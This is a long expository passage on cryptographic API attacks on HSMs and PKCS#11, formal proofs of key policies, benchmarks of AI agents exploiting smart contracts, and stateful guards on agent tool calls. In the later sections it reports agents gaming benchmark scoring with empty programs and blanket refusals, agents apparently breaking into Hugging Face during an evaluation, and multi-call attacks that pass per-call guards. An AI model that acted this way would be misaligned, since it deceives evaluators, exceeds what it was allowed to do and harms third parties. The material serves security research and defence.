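Cachin and Chandran (2008), in *A Secure Cryptographic Token Interface*, designed an interface from scratch at IBM's Zurich research laboratory. They included only the most important operations: generating and deriving keys, encryption, authentication and wrapping. Each key has a list of which users may do what with it, and it can serve only one of four purposes. A key that wraps other keys can never decrypt messages, which rules out the wrap-then-decrypt attack. A wrapped key carries a label with its attributes, and unwrapping fails if anyone has altered the label.

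The device records every successful call in a log, with the user, the input and the result. It uses the log to track which keys depend on which others. Key l depends on key k if anyone who learns k can also learn l, for instance because the device once wrapped l under k. Suppose a user has permission to read k but not l. If l has ever left the device wrapped under k, showing the user k would also reveal l. The device can detect this from the log, but not from k's own settings.

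The device also checks the log when importing keys. It refuses to unwrap anything with a key that it has ever disclosed to a user, because that user could have forged the wrapped key or changed its attributes. Whether a call is permitted therefore depends on earlier calls, as in the repaired airlock.

The full policy is complicated, but some of its guarantees are simple. A user who never had permission to read a key cannot break encryption done with that key or forge a signature with it. Once somebody marks a key as unextractable, no user can obtain its value.

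Programs written for existing devices would need changes to use the new interface. Cachin and Chandran identified a safe subset of PKCS#11 that enforces a similar policy, but a program that needs the rest of the standard would still not work. A complete log also grows for as long as the device is in use, which would be awkward for a smartcard.

### Tying a key's permitted uses to its wrapped form

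Clulow objected in 2003 that a wrapped key carries no record of what it is for. *How to wrap it up* (Dax, Künnemann and colleagues, 2019) adds that record using authenticated encryption with associated data. This method encrypts the key, attaches the record in readable form, and adds a tag that covers both. If anyone changes either one, decryption fails.

In their design, every key has a level, which nobody can change after the key is created:

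```
  level 1              data
  level 2              keys that encrypt data
  level 3 and above    keys that wrap keys of a lower level
```

When the device wraps a key, it attaches the key's level, which it restores on import. Ordinary decryption works only on items marked as level 1. A wrapped key has a higher level, so the device will not decrypt it as a message. It also will not import an encrypted message as a key, because the message is marked as data.

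IBM's control vectors had also tied a key's type to its wrapped form, but an insider could change the type using XOR. With authenticated encryption, the import fails if the level claimed for the key is false.

Under this design, a restored key can do everything the original could, whereas under secure templates it could encrypt new files but not decrypt old ones. Dax and colleagues say their policy offers more functions than any earlier one.

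Adding authenticated encryption to a device is not enough by itself. PKCS#11 gained two such methods in version 2.40, published in 2015, but the caller chose the initialisation vector, a number that must be different for every encryption. Both methods XOR the message m with a stream of bits, s, computed from the key k and the vector iv:

c = m ⊕ s(k, iv)

Steel pointed out the danger. If a caller wraps a key and then asks the device to encrypt the result with the same vector, the two streams cancel:

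c ⊕ s(k, iv) = m ⊕ s(k, iv) ⊕ s(k, iv) = m

The device returns the wrapped key unencrypted, although nobody requested decryption. The Visa module's all-zero key came from the same property of XOR.

Dax and colleagues therefore have the device choose the vector. Many cheap devices have no random number generator, so the vector can consist of a 64-bit device number and a 64-bit counter. At 10 million encryptions a second, the counter would take about 60,000 years to repeat. Two devices that share a key never use the same vector, because their device numbers differ.

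The design requires changes to the standard. The wrapping call has to return the vector the device chose, which version 2.40 did not support. The device also has to disable the call that changes attributes, and only the security officer may load a key in readable form, and only during set-up.

### Three kinds of user on an unchanged interface

Cloud companies now rent out HSMs that customers operate over a network. They offer the standard interface so that it works with any customer's programs, and customers cannot remove the dangerous calls. In *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, Focardi and Luccio (2021) therefore look for a way to protect keys without changing the interface. They divide users into three groups.

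Normal users are the accounts that everyday applications log in with, and an AI agent with access to an HSM would use one too. These accounts are the most exposed, so Focardi and Luccio assume an attacker may control all of them and make any call the standard allows.

Key managers create the keys that wrap other keys. PKCS#11 has no such role, so a key manager is technically a normal user. But people or special management programs use the account, and no everyday application ever has its password.

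The security officer creates accounts and decides which wrapping keys to mark as trusted, but cannot perform cryptographic operations with keys.

The device has to enforce one restriction on everyone: users may use a key that someone else created, but they may not change its attributes. Otherwise an attacker with a normal account could give a trusted wrapping key the decrypt attribute.

Five rules complete the configuration, and each blocks a known route to a key:

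| Rule | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Users create every sensitive key either as "wrap with trusted" or as unextractable | An attacker wraps the key under an ordinary key and decrypts it |
| The security officer trusts only keys that a key manager created for wrapping | The officer approves a wrapping key that an attacker controls |
| A trusted key only ever wraps and unwraps | An attacker uses the trusted key to decrypt what it has wrapped |
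| Key managers create trusted keys as unextractable | An attacker exports a trusted key and imports a copy that can decrypt |
| The device generates trusted keys itself | Somebody already knows the key, or has a copy with conflicting attributes |

A user cannot undo the first rule because both settings are permanent. The rule against exporting trusted keys is stricter than the one Delaune and colleagues tested, which let a trusted key leave the device under another trusted key. Their configuration also forbade conflicting attributes, whereas normal users here may change the attributes of their own keys freely.

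The rules protect the value of a key, but an attacker who controls a normal account can still use the key to decrypt messages and sign documents. Focardi and Luccio give the example of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. If an attacker gets temporary access to its HSM and signs false certificates, the authority can revoke those certificates. But if the attacker copies the signing key, the authority has to revoke the key, which invalidates every certificate signed with it. The attacker also no longer needs the HSM, so monitoring it will not reveal what they do with the key.

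### What the Tamarin prover established

Focardi and Luccio wanted a proof for any number of users, keys and sessions, which NuSMV could not provide, so they used the Tamarin prover. Tamarin starts from a forbidden outcome and searches backwards, finding which rules of the model could have led to it and what must have happened before that. When the search ends, it produces either a proof or a counterexample.

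The main argument is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose an attacker has learned k1, a key marked "wrap with trusted". In the model, k1 can leave the device only when a trusted key, k2, wraps it, so the attacker must be able to decrypt with k2. That requires k2 to have an attribute that lets it process data, to have left the device, or to exist somewhere else. But the key manager never gives k2 such an attribute, k2 cannot leave the device because the key manager created it as unextractable, and it does not exist elsewhere because the device generated it afresh. The attacker therefore cannot have learned k1. The argument does not depend on the number of keys or users.

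Tamarin may search forever, so Focardi and Luccio simplified the model to make the search end. They left out encryption and decryption calls and let the attacker use any key that has ever had the encrypt or decrypt attribute, even if somebody later switches the attribute off. The attacker can also use any extractable key without "wrap with trusted", since wrap-then-decrypt would reveal such a key anyway.

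These simplifications make the attacker stronger than a real one. They could cause false alarms, but they can't hide an attack that the full set of modelled calls would allow. They do create a technical problem, because the model has to distinguish a key it has given away from one the attacker has stolen. Focardi and Luccio solved this with a one-way function h. The model encrypts with h(k) instead of k, so k1 wrapped under k2 becomes

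senc(k1, h(k2)).

An attacker who receives h(k) can encrypt and decrypt with k but can't work out k itself, so if the attacker learns k, there must be a real leak.

Attributes that users can switch on and off caused problems in earlier models. In this model, every change is an event with a time. An attribute counts as on at a given moment if the latest change before that moment switched it on.

Tamarin proved three statements, that the attacker never learns

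- a key that the security officer has marked as trusted,
- a key created as unextractable, or
- a key created as "wrap with trusted".

The three proofs took about 22 seconds on a 2018 laptop. Focardi and Luccio also checked that each action in the model can occur, which matters because no secret could leak in a model where nothing can happen. All the checks together took about a minute and a half.

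The proof covers symmetric encryption, wrapping and the main attributes. Focardi and Luccio write that the model is expressive enough for all known API attacks. This seems too strong, because the model has no calls that derive one key from another, which Clulow had used to attack unextractable keys. The proof therefore does not fully support the claim that normal users can safely use the whole interface.

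### Applying the rules to AWS CloudHSM

AWS CloudHSM, Amazon's rented HSM service, already had the kind of key ownership the rules require. Its manual described a command for sharing a key with other users, who could then use the key but not change its attributes. Amazon's "crypto officer" acts as the security officer, and its "crypto users" serve as both normal users and key managers. A key manager can create a wrapping key, have it marked as trusted, and share it with the normal users.

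The manual also recommended "wrap with trusted", but did not mention API attacks. It emphasised instead that a trusted key can specify which attributes an imported key must have. Focardi and Luccio thought this gave a false sense of security, because a user could change the attributes after the import.

Customers usually run several HSMs in case one fails, which is difficult when trusted keys may not leave the device. The configuration therefore relies on Amazon's service to copy keys between the devices in a group, using a mechanism outside PKCS#11. The Tamarin model does not include this mechanism, so customers have to trust that Amazon built it properly.

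In 2021 Focardi and Luccio could not show that the rules would work with other providers. They found no public technical documentation for Utimaco's or Microsoft's service. In IBM's documentation they found the necessary kind of sharing only for groups of keys that did not support PKCS#11, and in Google's they found no mention of PKCS#11.

### What the proofs take for granted

The proof for the cloud configuration assumes that key managers and the security officer always follow rules that the device does not enforce. Focardi and Luccio acknowledge that an attacker who took over a key manager's account could carry out API attacks, and they allow one person to hold both privileged accounts. This setup is reasonable if the threat is a hacked web application, but it is a weak defence against dishonest staff, the threat that first led banks to buy HSMs.

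All these proofs also assume that the device behaves like the model. Six of the tokens that Tookan tested returned sensitive keys on request, so no choice of attributes would have made those tokens safe.

The third assumption is that encrypting something twice produces a larger expression, senc(senc(k1, k2), k2), from which an attacker without k2 learns nothing. With the methods added in version 2.40, encrypting k1 twice under k2 with the same initialization vector reveals k1. A symbolic model would miss this attack unless someone had thought to add a rule for it.

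Computational proofs avoid this problem by treating keys and messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with a realistic amount of computing time. They usually define security as a game. In Cachin and Chandran's version, a referee secretly tosses a coin. On one result the referee encrypts the messages that the attacker submits, and on the other a meaningless dummy message. The attacker may submit as many requests as time allows, and then guesses the coin toss. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

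| Pr[correct guess] − ½ |.

The ciphers are secure if this advantage is negligible for every such attacker. A computational proof for an interface shows that anyone who could break the interface could also break one of its ciphers. The proof therefore assumes only that the ciphers are secure in this sense, which is weaker than assuming they are perfect.

Working at this level reveals problems that symbolic models miss. Clulow's attack works even if a key wraps itself. Standard definitions of secure encryption do not cover a key encrypted under itself, so Cachin and Chandran require a wrapping method that stays secure in that case. Stanley-Oakes instead uses trusted keys to prevent such loops.

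Stanley-Oakes also requires more than keeping keys secret. Encrypting and signing through the interface must be as secure as using the ciphers on their own, even if the attacker obtains some keys and chooses which ones as the attack proceeds. This models leaks through, for example, a device's power consumption. Allowing such leaks makes the proof much harder, because one leaked wrapping key exposes every key beneath it and nobody knows in advance which keys will leak. The proof relies on guessing a path through the network of keys that have wrapped other keys. It also assumes that attributes never change and that public keys never wrap other keys.

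A symbolic proof is much easier to repeat than a computational one when a design changes, since a prover can recheck the new version in minutes. Dax and colleagues sought some of the benefits of both. They proved their policy in a symbolic model, then separately proved that the model's rules for what an attacker can deduce are justified for real ciphers, provided that no initialization vector repeats. They describe this second result as necessary for a full computational guarantee, but it does not provide one on its own.

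### The Caml Crush filter

Even a correct proof does not apply to a product that differs from the design. Caml Crush, the software filter that rejects dangerous PKCS#11 calls, included two sets of rules based on configurations that Bortolozzo and colleagues had found resistant to Tookan, but Stanley-Oakes found problems in both sets.

One set wraps a key's attributes along with the key and protects them with a message authentication code. The filter's configuration file stored the key for computing this code in plaintext. Anyone who could read the file could forge the attributes and make the wrap-then-decrypt attack work again. The programmers noted in a comment that users might prefer a key kept in a token, but Stanley-Oakes thought this understated the danger.

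The other set lets a caller turn an encryption key into an authentication key. Stanley-Oakes showed that some encryption and authentication methods are secure separately but completely insecure when they share a key. The filter is therefore safe only if its owner knows that the methods in use remain secure when they share a key.

In each case, the programmers made a sensible-looking choice about something the original analysis had not covered. Users wanted message authentication, and the filter had to keep its key somewhere. A guard for an AI agent could fail in the same way if its developers added a useful function after verifying the rest.

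### Turning a key policy into a model

One way to narrow this gap is to generate the formal model from the policy that the device will enforce. Busi and colleagues took a step towards this in 2025. They describe a policy as a diagram with a node for each type of key and one for data. An arrow from one node to another means that keys of the first type may encrypt or decrypt items of the second:

```
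  Safe       K1 ---> K2 ---> data

  Unsafe     K1 ---> K2 ---> data
             K1 ---> K1
```

Each permission becomes one Tamarin rule. In the safe policy, anything that a K1 key unwraps must be a K2 key, so its type is certain. The unsafe policy adds one permission, which lets K1 keys wrap each other. A key unwrapped by a K1 key could then be of either type, and a caller can choose the wrong type. The same key can then wrap other keys and decrypt data.

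Busi and colleagues tested five policies:

| Policy | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| K1 wraps K2, and K2 encrypts data | Safe | 0.3 s |
| The same, with one more level of wrapping | Safe | 12.1 s |
| K1 also wraps K1 | Attack found | 6.6 s |
| K1 wraps two types, one of which wraps a further type | Attack found | 22.1 s |
| A three-type variant of the branching policy | Safe | 4.3 s |

"Safe" here allows for some keys to leak. A key stays secret unless somebody leaks that key or one above it in the hierarchy.

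The researchers still wrote the rules and some of the proof by hand. Tamarin needed a lemma for each policy stating where every decrypted item could have come from, and finding one sometimes took trial and error. The researchers hope to generate both the rules and the lemmas automatically. Larger policies may take too long to analyze, since one extra level of wrapping made the analysis 40 times slower. The method also can't yet handle secure templates, because Tamarin's search does not end. Busi and colleagues report that other work has verified these templates using a proof assistant.

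### Safety, lost functions and compatibility

Every remedy takes something away from the people who use the device:

| Remedy | What users lose | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cachin and Chandran's interface | Calls outside a small core, and keys with several purposes | The device and the programs that use it |
| Dax and colleagues' authenticated wrapping | Changing a key's attributes, and wrapping with public keys | The device and the standard's wrapping call |
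| Stanley-Oakes's version of secure templates | Some uses of imported keys, and changing attributes | The rules the device enforces |
| Focardi and Luccio's roles | Exporting or importing trusted wrapping keys | How staff manage keys, and on some devices who may change attributes |

Focardi and Luccio's configuration is the easiest to adopt, because a customer whose device supports key ownership can start using it without waiting for anyone. Everyday programs can still make all their usual calls. But two organisations that need a common wrapping key cannot import one as trusted, and a company cannot use some wrapping keys to protect others.

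Authenticated wrapping allows such a hierarchy, and the device enforces the policy itself instead of relying on staff. That makes it the better long-term solution. But it works only between devices that support it, so the standard needs to include it.

OASIS has had proposals for this for over a decade. Steel submitted one in 2014, and *PKCS11 wrapping with templates v2* (2016) would have encrypted each key together with a list of its attributes. Busi and colleagues noted that the standard did not adopt the idea, but version 3.2 has since moved at least partly toward it. A new function called C_UnwrapKeyAuthenticated appears in a list of corrections to the draft that its editor, Bong (2025), posted that October.

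The function may not solve the problem, because authentication can show that nobody has altered a wrapped key without showing what the key is for. To get the protection that Dax and colleagues proved, the device has to include the key's permitted uses in the authenticated data and enforce them on import. It also has to refuse to wrap the same key by any older, unauthenticated method, which makes it hard to keep supporting existing programs. Compatibility remains a priority for the committee, whose co-chair circulated a draft statement about version 3.2 promising "maintaining compatibility with existing security infrastructure" (Fenwick, 2026).

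The committee approved the specification in November 2025, and four organisations, including the HSM makers Entrust and Utimaco, reported using it. In *OASIS PKCS #11 Press Release & Call for Sponsor Quotes*, Minto (2026) expected it to become a full OASIS standard in June 2026.

The advice to users has changed less. The security chapter of OASIS's usage guide for version 3.2 warns about attacks on an old method of padding encrypted messages and recommends a newer one. It doesn't mention wrap-then-decrypt or explain how to manage trusted keys, and it keeps the old assurance about sensitive keys. The guide still describes only two types of user, so owners have to look elsewhere to learn about having a separate key manager.

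## How well AI agents find unsafe sequences

Tookan could combine calls in ways nobody had tried, but only after specialists had written down what each call does. An AI agent might also be able to work out what the calls do, by reading the documentation or the code, forming a guess and testing it. Most of the evidence on whether agents can do this comes from smart contracts. These are programs stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Many smart contracts hold money, and some lend it or exchange one currency for another.

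A smart contract closely fits the definition of a security API. Anyone may call its public functions, in any order and with any parameters, and the code alone determines what happens. Its policy might be that nobody can withdraw more than they are owed. The forbidden outcome is usually a wrong balance rather than a leaked key, which makes an attack's success easy to measure. Researchers can copy a blockchain from a past date, give an agent access to the copy, and check whether the agent ends up with money it shouldn't have.

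### SCONE-bench

In a project run with Anthropic's research fellowship, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets the contract's source code, details such as its balances, a private copy of the blockchain and a million units of the blockchain's own currency. It has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. An attempt succeeds if the program leaves the agent at least 0.1 units richer. Each model gets eight attempts at each contract, and the contract counts as exploited if any attempt succeeds.

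Together, ten models broke 207 of the 405 contracts. Their training data may have included accounts of the thefts, so the results for later thefts are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 broke 13 of the 20 contracts that thieves robbed after its training data ended.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported a new run on 12 thefts from after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release partly because of its skill at this kind of work, broke all 12 contracts, including one that no other model tested could break. Twelve is a small number, though. If these contracts were a random sample, a model able to break only 78% of such contracts would still break all 12 about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

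Both teams emphasise the money stolen, which for Mythos Preview came to $35 million in simulation. The amount is a useful measure of the danger to contract owners but a poor one of an agent's skill. In the 2025 results, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, and Xiao, Killian and colleagues found almost no correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount a thief could take.

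### One call or several

SCONE-bench scores a success the same whether it takes one call or many. The two new flaws the project found show why this matters. In October 2025, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found these two flaws, which were worth $3,694 together.

In one of these contracts, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards also credited the caller with extra tokens, because the developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only. The agent called the function repeatedly and then sold the tokens. In the other, a function for withdrawing fees did not check who was supposed to receive them.

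Neither is a clear case of an unsafe sequence. The agent did repeat the rewards call, but the first call already broke the policy by giving the caller something for nothing. A reviewer who read each function separately could have caught both flaws. They are more like the flaw in the security tokens that returned a sensitive key on request than like the wrap-then-decrypt attack.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring sequences. It tested agents on 200 past thefts and scored each attempt by how much of the original thief's profit the agent matched, up to 100%. It also sorted the thefts by difficulty. Easy thefts take a single step. Medium ones take several and often begin with a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. Hard ones run through several separate financial services.

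| Model | Single step | Several steps | Several services |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 50.5% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.8% | 46.3% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.3% | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 14.6% | 0.0% |

The four models differ most on attacks that need several steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches the two leaders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on single-step thefts but falls behind on multi-step ones. Both leaders score higher on multi-step thefts than on single-step ones, so needing more than one call was no longer much of an obstacle in itself for the best models of early 2026.

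However, Huang and colleagues told the agents what type of flaw to exploit and which function contained it. In a separate test without those hints, GPT-5.5 had to name both the type and the function. It succeeded in 43.2% of single-step cases, 34.9% of those with several steps and 27.9% of those involving several services. It was therefore worse at identifying flaws when the attacks were more complicated, even though it could often build such attacks when given the hints.

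Familiarity with past thefts also helped. Claude Opus 4.7 located the flaw in 36.3% of thefts from before 2025 but 20.9% of later ones. Its score for carrying out the theft fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that published accounts of a theft help more with naming the flaw than with writing a working attack.

Two features of the benchmark limit what we can infer from it about HSMs. First, a language model sorted the cases by difficulty, so the boundaries between the classes are rough. Second, nearly all the thefts fit into a single transaction, a bundle of calls that the blockchain carries out completely or not at all. HSM calls take effect one by one, so a failed experiment may leave a changed attribute or a log entry behind.

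### EVMbench and a conflicting result

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark that the company made with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. The benchmark contains 117 serious smart contract flaws from 40 audits, most of them from public auditing competitions. Agents have to find the flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, or use them to steal the contract's funds on a private test blockchain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the stealing task, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier.

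Agents did best at theft. OpenAI attributes this to the clear goal, which lets an agent keep going until the money is gone. When asked to find all the flaws in a contract, agents sometimes stopped after the first.

That pattern led EVMbench's developers to conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) disagree in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They collected 22 thefts that happened after every model they tested had been released. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. But when five agents each tried to carry out all 22 thefts, with six hours per theft, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

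According to Peng and colleagues, the agents spent most of their time reading code and looking up balances without settling on a plan. Some did not know enough about the contracts the target relied on, and some gave up after several failed transactions. Others could not put together the necessary sequence of approvals, loans and state changes.

None out of 110 is hard to reconcile with the 12 out of 12 that Cheng and colleagues reported two months later. Mythos Preview was a stronger model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 had already broken 13 of 20 unfamiliar contracts on SCONE-bench and the newer Opus 4.6 broke none of these 22. The two tests used different contracts and gave the agents different amounts of help. SCONE-bench gives the agent a large sum of money, a summary of balances and a tool that finds the best route for exchanging currencies, and it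 counts the best of eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made their agents look up the blockchain's state and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves.

A success rate therefore describes an agent together with its tools and starting information, so it is risky to apply any of these percentages to a broker. One of Peng's co-authors works for BlockSec, a firm that sells audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI were testing their own models, so commercial interests don't settle which figures to trust.

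Agents can carry out long sequences when the flaw that lets them in is simple. In one EVMbench task, the contract didn't check who was assigning a manager's role. GPT-5.3-Codex gave itself that role, set the fees to zero and sold tokens at a good price, using 11 transactions in all. The same contract had two other flaws that required more complicated manipulation of fees, and none of the 15 agent configurations that Peng and colleagues tried exploited either.

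The benchmark's answers also contain mistakes, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), another auditing firm. It reviewed some of the more recent flaws in EVMbench and judged that no one could exploit four of them. One supposedly allowed a user to cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. But the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract blocks the cancellation of any order without an owner. As in the repaired airlock, the first call changes the state so that the second one fails. An agent that overlooked this safeguard and reported the double refund would have gained a point.

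### Leaving the search to a model checker

An agent can use a model checker to find an unsafe sequence instead of working it out itself. NuSMV found its seven-call attack on PKCS#11 using rules that each described a single call. The writer of such rules has to understand each call but doesn't have to foresee how seven of them will interact. An agent that could turn documentation into correct rules would have most of what it needed to find such attacks.

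Early results were discouraging. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 700 formal models of cryptographic schemes, written in the languages of seven verification tools. The language models were fairly good at explaining a formal model and filling in gaps. They had trouble writing a complete one from a description, translating one into another tool's language, or correcting one that was wrong. The highest overall score was 48.7 out of 100, by Claude-3.5, which is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

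Letting agents run the verification tool as they work seems to help a great deal. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents that produces models for the Tamarin prover. One agent writes rules for what the protocol does, and another writes the security properties it should have. A third decides which agent runs next, based on Tamarin's output. After each new rule, Tamarin checks that the protocol can still run to completion, which exposes errors soon after an agent makes them.

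The researchers wrote plain-language descriptions of ten security protocols, then made 101 variants with harmless changes and 38 with deliberate flaws. Including the originals, this gave 149 tasks. They counted a flaw as exposed if Tamarin, running on the agents' model, found that a property failed as expected.

| System | Language model | Flaws exposed | Agreement with the expert model's results |
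|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA | Qwen 3.5-plus | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0.961 | 0.534 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.866 | 0.526 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 0.753 | 0.594 |

All four systems could run Tamarin. MASTA exposed every flaw, despite using a weaker language model than two of its competitors. It averaged 21 minutes and about ten Tamarin runs per task. OpenCode used the same language model as MASTA and ran Tamarin more than twice as often, but exposed fewer flaws, so how the agents divided the work evidently also mattered.

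The measure behind the perfect score does not penalise false alarms, so a formal model in which every property failed would also score 1.000. The last column partly checks for this by comparing Tamarin's results on the agents' model with its results on an expert's model, and it deducts points for suspiciously short proofs. MASTA scored only 0.567 on that measure.

How much the errors matter depends on who is using the model. An attacker can tolerate false alarms because they can quickly check a suspected sequence by trying it on the real interface, as Tookan did to confirm its attacks. A designer has no similar test to show that an interface is safe.

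Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn designers in *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* that a generated model can pass every check and still describe the wrong protocol. Automatic repair can make this worse, because it can make a proof succeed by weakening the attacker or removing the step that made the attack possible. In their system, a person therefore reviews a structured summary of the protocol before the software generates any formal model, and later repairs are not allowed to change what that person approved.

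### From contracts and protocols to HSMs

No agent in these tests had to extract a key from an HSM, real or simulated. The smart contract benchmarks set a similar kind of task, but on a different kind of interface. MASTA and CrypFormBench cover the right kind of cryptography, but they test writing formal models rather than attacking a device. MASTA's protocols also have a fairly fixed message order, unlike a security API, and the researchers chose only those that Tamarin could analyse by itself within ten minutes.

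A direct test on PKCS#11 would be hard to interpret because an agent could succeed by recalling the answer. Clulow's attack was published in 2003 and is very probably in the training data of any recent model. A fair test would need an interface that researchers designed for the purpose and kept private. AI discoveries of mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic schemes don't show how well agents find unsafe combinations of calls, because that takes a different skill. One such discovery is the weakness that Claude Mythos Preview found in the proposed signature standard HAWK, in work that Anthropic published in July 2026.

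There is therefore good evidence that AI agents can find unsafe sequences in smart contracts, and it is plausible that they can do so in HSMs and brokers. With smart contracts, the best agents have shown that they can plan several dependent calls against unfamiliar code and correct the plan when a call fails. Those abilities are most of what an API attack requires, and many of the published attacks on HSMs took fewer calls than the smart contract thefts did.

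### Ability and inclination

All these benchmarks measure what an agent can do when asked to attack. Huang and colleagues had the models' safety filters switched off where possible, to measure the limit of the models' ability. The scores do not measure how often an agent with an ordinary job, such as paying invoices, would look for an unsafe sequence.

If an attacker takes control of the agent through prompt injection, or its owner is dishonest, the risk depends mostly on the agent's ability to find an unsafe sequence, though the model may refuse. The agent's inclination to attack matters when nobody has asked for an attack but one would help it finish its task or score well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to an investigation by the independent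 evaluator METR.

Huang and colleagues found less serious examples while building their benchmark. An early version gave partial credit for any attack program that compiled, and agents collected it by submitting empty programs. Another version gave full marks for any repair that stopped the theft, and some agents made the contract's function reject every call, including those from honest users. In both cases, the rules allowed what the agents did, but the researchers did not want the result. They closed both loopholes.

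These incidents prove that such behaviour happens, but they do not show how often an agent using a broker would do it. HSM designers did not know how often bank programmers would be dishonest either, and they still planned for a dishonest one. A broker's designer has the same reason to plan for the rare agent that looks for an unsafe sequence of calls.

### Source code, a goal and free retries

Smart contract benchmarks are usually easier for an agent than a live broker would be. The agent is often given the source code, told that there is something to steal, and allowed unlimited failed attempts.

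Source code helps agents find errors in programs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) reports a test on 262 compiled programs whose source code had never been public. The agents had to work out what each program did from its machine code, which the researchers had often disguised. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, earned 61.4% of the available marks but completely solved only 31.5% of the programs.

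An API attack depends much less on the source code, because the flaw is in what the calls are supposed to do. Bond and Anderson found some HSM flaws just by reading published documentation. To do its job, an agent that uses a broker must have some description of the calls. It may not have the broker's policy, though, and would then have to discover the rules by making requests and seeing which fail.

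Knowing that a flaw exists makes a larger difference. Peng and colleagues report that hints raised one agent's score for theft on EVMbench from 65.2% to 95.7%. When GPT-5 searched 2,849 contracts with no assurance that any was vulnerable, it found two flaws, and nobody can tell how many it missed. But the search cost only $1.22 per contract, so an attacker could afford to search a great many contracts without finding a flaw.

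Free retries also raise the scores. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking a contract on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in eight is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83.

An agent that looks very capable on a benchmark might therefore fail four times out of five when it has only one attempt. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent may make the same mistake each time. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found that newer models gained less from extra attempts than older ones.

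An agent that searches for an unsafe sequence on a live broker may be cut off before it finds one. The design by Jin and colleagues limits how many requests an agent may make, and an owner who notices a run of strange refusals can withdraw the agent's access. Such limits work best when the agent has to experiment on the broker itself. If the broker's code or a detailed description is public, the agent can do most of its searching on a copy or in a formal model, where failed attempts don't count against it. The broker would then receive only the few calls in the finished sequence, and its policy would permit each one.

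## Rules that judge whole sequences of AI tool calls

A guard that checks each call separately cannot stop a harmful sequence if every call in it passes inspection. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that spread harm over several such calls, and most of the AI agents completed the harmful sequence more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told one model, GPT-4.1, to weigh harms and benefits before every call, at least 58.6% of the attacks still worked. Other researchers have therefore built guards that run outside the model and track what the agent has already done.

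### A guard with two states

An agent acts through tools, such as a file reader or an email sender, and a request to one of them is a tool call. Suppose a company decides that once an agent has read confidential data, it may send nothing outside the company. To enforce this, the guard has to remember only one fact:

```
               read confidential data
    CLEAN   ---------------------------->   TAINTED

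    reading allowed                         reading allowed
    sending allowed                         sending refused
```

No arrow leads back to the clean state. Here is a session of three calls:

| Call | State before | Guard's answer | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the price list to a customer | Clean | Allowed | Clean |
| Read the salary file | Clean | Allowed | Tainted |
| Email the price list to a second customer | Tainted | Refused | Tainted |

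The first and third calls differ only in the recipient, so the calls themselves don't explain why the guard allows one and refuses the other. As with the repaired airlock, the two states also let us prove that the agent cannot send out confidential data in a session of any length, because it has nothing confidential to send in the clean state and cannot send anything in the tainted state. The proof assumes that the guard recognises every confidential file and every way of sending data out.

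The guard's memory is an example of taint, a label recording that a session or value has come into contact with sensitive or untrusted data. This guard labels the whole session, so it refuses to send the price list the second time even though the list contains nothing confidential. Labelling individual values would be more precise, but a language model can draw on everything it has read when it writes a message, so it is hard to tell which values influenced the result.

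### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Some of this over-blocking is unavoidable. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and stops it just before a violation. One of his examples was a rule against sending messages after reading a file.

Let Π be the set of all runs a system can produce. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so it has to judge each run σ by itself, using some test P:

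the system obeys the policy ⇔ P(σ) holds for every σ in Π

Because a monitor can use only the steps taken so far, a policy must meet two further conditions. Once a run has failed the test, no continuation may make it acceptable again. Every bad run must also fail after a finite number of steps, because otherwise the monitor could never stop it. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens.

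The rule against sending after reading is a safety property because it is broken at a definite moment, when the first forbidden message is sent. A rule that every request eventually gets an answer is not a safety property, because however long a request has waited, the answer could still come.

The rule "Confidential data must not influence what leaves the company" fails the first condition. What a message reveals about the salary file depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, but the monitor sees only the run that happened. The PIN checks leaked information in the same way. A "no" was informative only because a different PIN would have produced a "yes".

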